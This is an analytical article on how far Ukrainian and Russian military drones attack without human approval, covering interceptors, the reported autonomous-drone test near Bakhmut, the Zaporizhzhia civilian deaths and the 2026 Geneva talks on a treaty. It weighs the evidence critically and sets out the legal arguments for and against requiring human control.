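Interceptor drones automate more of the attack because the target is moving through the air and a defender may face dozens of Shaheds in one night. Radar or another sensor first gives the target's rough position. The interceptor's software then has to find the Shahed in the drone's camera image, follow it and steer the drone into it.

In the June announcement, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that a new generation of interceptors was already destroying Shaheds autonomously, and that a company in the Brave1 cluster had developed technology able to automate 95% of the interception process. The ministry didn't explain whether the 95% refers to steps, flying time or something else, so the remaining 5% could be a routine check or the decision to attack.

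An automated interception can still miss, so the figure is not a success rate. No outside check of it has appeared. The figure is also easy to confuse with another 95%. In September 2026 the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That number covers drones in general, including those that pilots fly from start to finish.

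An interceptor can lose track of a small aircraft against cloud or darkness. It might also chase a Ukrainian drone by mistake, and wreckage can fall on people below. More autonomy is still comparatively safe in interceptors because a Shahed has no crew, so a wrong identification in the air is less likely to kill someone than the same error against a vehicle on the ground. The technology is in combat use, but the ministry hasn't published how many interceptions took place without a pilot, so the evidence supports only a claim of "limited use".

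### Drones that search an area

Area search leaves the operator with the least control. The operator chooses the area and the kinds of target allowed there, then sends the drone. The software finds an individual target and attacks it without further human approval. A drone that does this meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine comes close to describing such a drone in its announcement about Avengers Labs. It says that two of the most common uses for models trained on the platform's data are terminal guidance and unmanned systems that enter an assigned area, detect a target by themselves and act "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase could mean attacking the target, or reporting it and waiting for approval. Although models are commonly trained for this second use, it may not be common at the front.

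Soldiers describe more limited autonomy. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer who goes by "Jack" said that current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. In October 2026, Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported tests of drones that find, follow and destroy targets, and quoted Ukrainian troops as saying that people still make the decision to attack. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, also judged that neither side had reached a fully autonomous battlefield, but she thought one with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years.

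Some drones may already be able to do more than their crews allow. According to LB.ua, soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones can recognise a target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat, makes the Bumblebee. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone only flies the last stretch by itself after the link fails, or that it also chooses the target.

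A pilot may also be flying a drone towards a target that a program proposed, so looking only at the drone can understate what software does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (June 2026) argues that the programs that combine sensor data and select targets should count as part of the weapon.

Area search can fail in all the ways that terminal guidance can, but with nobody there to notice. A model trained to recognise soldiers may fail to detect that one is surrendering or badly wounded. It could also misclassify a civilian's van as an army truck. Russia faces the same problem, and the next section describes one case, in which a drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

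### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an article headlined *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, a claim that goes well beyond what Ukrainian troops describe. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who spoke at a press event in London hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

By his account, a team sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. When they reached an assigned area, they switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and began to look for targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Crews who later flew piloted drones over the area concluded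 that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy is the only named witness. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said that he knows of the test first-hand, though his present company took no part. Kyiv has not confirmed the story. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako thought it probably never would, because Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons. *Line Crossed?* (2026), an earlier notice in the same journal, reported that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, which is too strong a word for one man's account of a test his company did not run.

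The published accounts do not identify the unit, the drones' maker or the exact day, and no footage has come out. The drones had no video link, so nobody watched the attacks as they happened. The crews who came later saw the results and inferred the cause, but artillery or another drone could have killed the same men on a busy stretch of front. We also can't judge how well the ten drones performed from the loss of two soldiers and a truck, since several drones may have crashed or struck the same target.

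There are still reasons to take Kokhanovskyy seriously. He described something that is hard to reconcile with his government's policy, at an event its embassy had arranged. The basic parts, a cheap quadcopter and software that recognises people and vehicles, were available in 2024. However, he sells drones and gains from a reputation for advanced technology. Bondar also wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, though her interviewees may not have known about a small secret test, or may not have thought that a single trial counted.

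The test probably took place, but the deaths are plausible rather than proven. The test may not have been the first such case in any war, because United Nations experts had earlier reported that a Turkish drone attacked retreating fighters without a human decision. New Scientist described the Ukrainian mission as a one-off. One academic it consulted inferred that keeping people involved had proved more effective, but legal worries or fear of hitting Ukrainian troops would explain equally well why the mission was not repeated.

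### The Hornet strikes

Press claims about the Hornet, a one-way attack drone with a range of about 200 kilometres, involve far more attacks. It costs around $5,000, carries 5 kilograms of explosives and is backed by Schmidt, according to Udinmwen's *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (2026). 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reported that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in the three months to early September 2026, or over 100 a day. If they all chose their own targets, autonomous attacks would already be routine.

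The columnist Cory Alpert wrote in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Hornets had struck supply routes around Mariupol in June "all without human intervention". He gave no source for the lack of human intervention, and neither the maker nor the Ukrainian military appears to have publicly made such a claim.

He wrote that the Hornets were programmed to "lock on to targets", which could also describe ordinary terminal guidance, where a drone locks on after a person has picked the target. The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion, because CSIS found that Ukraine's military uses it loosely for almost any unmanned system.

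*Meet the Drones Attacking Russia* (Korshak, 2026), published in the Kyiv Post the same month, gives people a larger role. It describes small reconnaissance aircraft that locate trains, fuel stores and air defences in occupied southern Ukraine and pass the targets to strike units. According to the article, success in that campaign, which includes the Hornet, "comes down to the pilots". A Hornet could still have attacked on its own, but on the public evidence, people most likely chose the targets of the June strikes, and software perhaps steered the final approach.

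## The dispute over human control of attacks

Ukraine's official position is that a human stays in the loop on combat decisions. Danylo Tsvok, the head of A1, told Hunder in June 2026 that AI systems could eventually outpace humans. He expected that if the fighting continued for another three to five years, it would become a "war of operating systems", in which the side whose system had more data and interpreted it better would gain the advantage. If he is right, waiting for a person's approval will become a greater disadvantage as the rest of the fighting speeds up, and Ukraine will come under pressure to abandon the principle even if nobody in Kyiv wants to.

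### How binding the principle is

A principle like this can be a law, an order that officers must obey, or just a description of what units currently do. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) states that the Ministry of Defence's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the ministry has instructions for particular systems but no general policy. The article does not name the rules, so it leaves open who issued them, which weapons they cover and what happens to a unit that breaks them.

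The rule, as the article describes it, is also hard to reconcile with weapons already in use. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone with terminal guidance, nobody can verify anything in the final stage, and the ministry itself has announced interceptors that destroy Shaheds autonomously. Either approval given earlier in the flight satisfies the rule, or units do not follow it strictly. Tsvok makes an exception for a gun turret left to work alone where only the enemy can approach, which suggests that commanders have some discretion.

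Ukraine was among the main signatories of a 2026 declaration on military AI, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*. The non-binding declaration emphasises human control over AI systems, clear military command and risk assessment. BTW Media reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed it.

International humanitarian law, the treaties and custom that govern how wars are fought, binds Ukraine but does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack. It does require attackers to verify their targets, and many states must also review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out. Ukraine is a party to that protocol, so it must consider whether a new drone could be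 used lawfully, but it does not have to publish its conclusion.

### The case for more autonomy

One argument for more autonomy is national survival. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media. He added that international law will always clash with that to some extent. Another argument is that Russia has more soldiers. Tsvok told LB.ua that AI is Ukraine's asymmetric response to the enemy's greater numbers, and Ukraine is already using ground robots to try to make up for its shortage of front-line troops. A soldier who has to watch one drone's video until impact cannot supervise several others properly.

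If a person had to approve every attack at the last moment, Russia could stop an attack just by jamming the drone before approval.

The number of incoming drones also matters, though perhaps less than it seems. If 60 Shaheds reached a region within ten minutes and an operator needed 20 seconds to approve each interception, the approvals would take 20 minutes of work, which two operators could share. Approving attacks takes far less labour than steering interceptors by hand, so even a large raid does not by itself require removing people from the decision. A bigger difficulty is that an interceptor's camera may show the target clearly only near the end of the chase, when little time is left for a person to approve the attack.

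Speed is a weaker reason to remove human approval in attacks on the ground. Even with DELTA, artillery takes minutes to respond to a report, so removing an approval that takes a few seconds would hardly shorten the response.

Russia's own development of military AI is the hardest point to answer. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April that he was concerned about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities. At the United Nations in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that human control was the priority for many delegations but said Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* explains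 that governments want responsible limits but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them.

This is a good reason for Ukraine not to give up a real military advantage on its own, but it does not show that removing human control creates one. Whatever Russia is building, a drone would be a bad weapon for Ukraine if it attacked decoys or Ukrainian soldiers.

### The case for limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. But attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A pilot can check the target on screen until the link fails. Without a pilot, people have to check the target before launch or rely on the software to do it.

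Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. In a swarm, a decision to kill may come from exchanges between many sensors and drones, but the law treats each attack as the result of one decision.

His account fits some systems better than others. A program that recognises vehicles normally stops learning when training ends, so it does not change in flight. It can still fail on scenes unlike its training footage, and testing cannot cover every scene. Human Rights Watch therefore objected when states drafting possible rules deleted a passage on making the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use.

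The remaining objection concerns responsibility. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, said in Geneva in March that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). One reason, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, is that international criminal law generally requires intent, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone killed someone unforeseeably while nobody was watching. He also wants the companies that build these systems to be liable.

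Opponents of a treaty reply that commanders are already answerable, because whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for the damage and for taking precautions beforehand. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is enough. That law places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

This reply has considerable merit. A commander who sends a drone that cannot tell a van from an army truck into a busy town may be acting unlawfully, whatever the drone then does. A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces, even without proof that a particular soldier had criminal intent. But evidence can be hard to obtain. Without a video link, investigators may never learn what the drone recognised or why it attacked, and a drone that explodes on impact may destroy its own records.

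Hoskins called the human-in-the-loop framework "a nonsensical argument", because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. In his scenario, an operator who agrees with the machine and turns out to be right pleases everyone, while one who overrules it gains little even when correct. If he is right, requiring an operator's approval may provide someone to blame without giving that person much control. He did not measure this effect, and the ministry has not published figures on how often Ukrainian operators reject the software's suggestions, which would help to test his claim.

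### The Zaporizhzhia case

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, it looked like a small model aeroplane, and its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. Forensic analysis showed it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter.

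He concludes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that the law has trouble with deaths like these because nobody intended them. But artillery crews who fire at a fuel depot do not select a victim either. Existing law already covers unintended deaths by forbidding attacks on civilian objects and, when the target is military, requiring the attacker to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Fuel tanks can be a lawful target if they supply an army, but these stood at a gas station, and exploding propane could have killed people nearby even if the drone had flown perfectly. The most important legal question, whether anyone should have ordered this attack, would be the same for a piloted drone.

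The drone hit a building on the way and apparently did not mistake people for propane tanks. A piloted drone can also hit a building, but a pilot with a working video link might have climbed over it, turned away or noticed the people. Without the link, nobody had that chance. The case therefore supports the argument for human supervision, although it is weaker evidence that software chooses the wrong targets.

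It also shows how hard it can be in practice to hold anyone answerable. Investigators could examine the wreckage, but prosecutors would need to identify and detain the people who launched the drone, and Russia is unlikely to help. A new treaty would face the same obstacle, though it could make the duties clearer, perhaps by banning flights like this one outright. Prosecutors would then not have to reconstruct what the software had recognised.

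It is unclear how the operators specified the target. They may have given the drone the position of this particular gas station, in which case it resembled a small cruise missile. Or they may have told it to look for any propane tanks in an area, in which case the software chose the individual target and the drone was an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

### Choosing a category before launch

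Some governments would accept a decision made before launch as human control. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey's delegate said that references to control in the Geneva text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On this view, a commander who approves the area and the kind of target has exercised control, and the drone only carries out the order.

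Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees a loophole here. Once jamming cuts the link, the only choices that remain are those made before launch, when nobody has seen the target. The model has been trained to recognise a category of target without being shown the actual vehicle or building.

Choosing a category of target gives a person some control, but how much depends on what else the drone could meet. A commander can say fairly exactly what a drone will hit if it flies for two minutes over a field where several sources have confirmed only enemy tanks, but not if the same drone spends an hour over a town. The ICRC's points about who, what, when and where can serve as a practical test. If the commander cannot answer them reasonably well before launch, choosing a category does not give enough control.

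The kind of target also matters, because approval before launch is much harder to defend for weapons that hunt people. A tank remains a military target during the flight, though an ambulance may stop beside it. But a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight by the time the drone arrives, and the law then protects them. By the drone maker's account, the drones in the reported Bakhmut test would kill everything they saw. They could meet the ICRC's standard only if the team had good reason to believe that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter.

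### Interceptors and weapons aimed at people

A Shahed has nobody on board who could surrender, so an interceptor that attacks one without human approval does not raise the same problem as a drone that hunts soldiers. Requiring approval could also lead to civilian deaths, because a Shahed may hit an apartment block if the operator hesitates, whereas a vehicle on a road may get away.

Many supporters of a treaty make a similar distinction. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", as well as systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that states had not addressed weapons aimed at people. An interceptor that reliably attacks only unmanned aircraft would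 probably escape such a ban, though other rules could still apply.

An interceptor might mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, though commanders can reduce that danger by keeping crewed aircraft out of the area. They can also limit the harm from falling wreckage by choosing where interceptions take place. Inspectors could tell little from the airframe alone about what a weapon will attack, because someone could retrain similar tracking software on vehicles or people. An exemption for interceptors would therefore have to cover a particular weapon with particular software.

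### The review conference in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade, mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework with five protocols that each cover a specific kind of weapon. A group of government experts has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. The report contained elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement should be binding, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

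The review conference opened on 16 November and was meant to last five days. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol. The legal news site Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The group's better-known figure of 130 covers countries worldwide, including some outside the convention. Both counts come from a campaigner, and being open to talks is weaker than wanting a ban, but the pro-treaty side clearly had a majority.

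A majority was not enough because the convention works by consensus and any of its 128 member states can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate had complained that some countries and campaigners used "very often invented" humanitarian concerns to push for bans, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

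Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters of a treaty were giving up one phrase after another by the end of the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
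| Overnight | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

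The Swiss are partly right, because the experts now have a mandate to draft a text, but Russia and the United States kept their veto over its content and legal force. The mandate is unlikely to restrain anyone in Ukraine soon. Even if the experts finish in 2028 and states adopt a binding protocol, it will apply only to countries that join, and Russia could stay out.

### Ukraine's position in the talks

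Ukraine's view of a treaty is much less clear than its view of human control. At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) supported the CCW and aligned itself with a statement by the European Union. In its own remarks, it discussed topics including Russian cluster munitions and weapons that Iran and North Korea had supplied to Russia, but not autonomous weapons. Løvold, Jurist and ABC News do not mention a Ukrainian position in their accounts of the November conference either.

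The evidence does not establish that Ukraine is either an opponent or a firm supporter of a treaty. Ukraine aligned itself with the EU in 2025, but EU members themselves differed in emphasis. At the September meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate, while France hoped for one "to discuss a future instrument". Ukraine may be avoiding a promise that could restrict its weapons during a war, or its diplomats may have had more urgent business.

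The drafting in 2027 and 2028 may force states to decide more clearly whether it is enough for a person to approve an attack before the drone loses its link to the operator. Many Ukrainian drones already depend on such approval.
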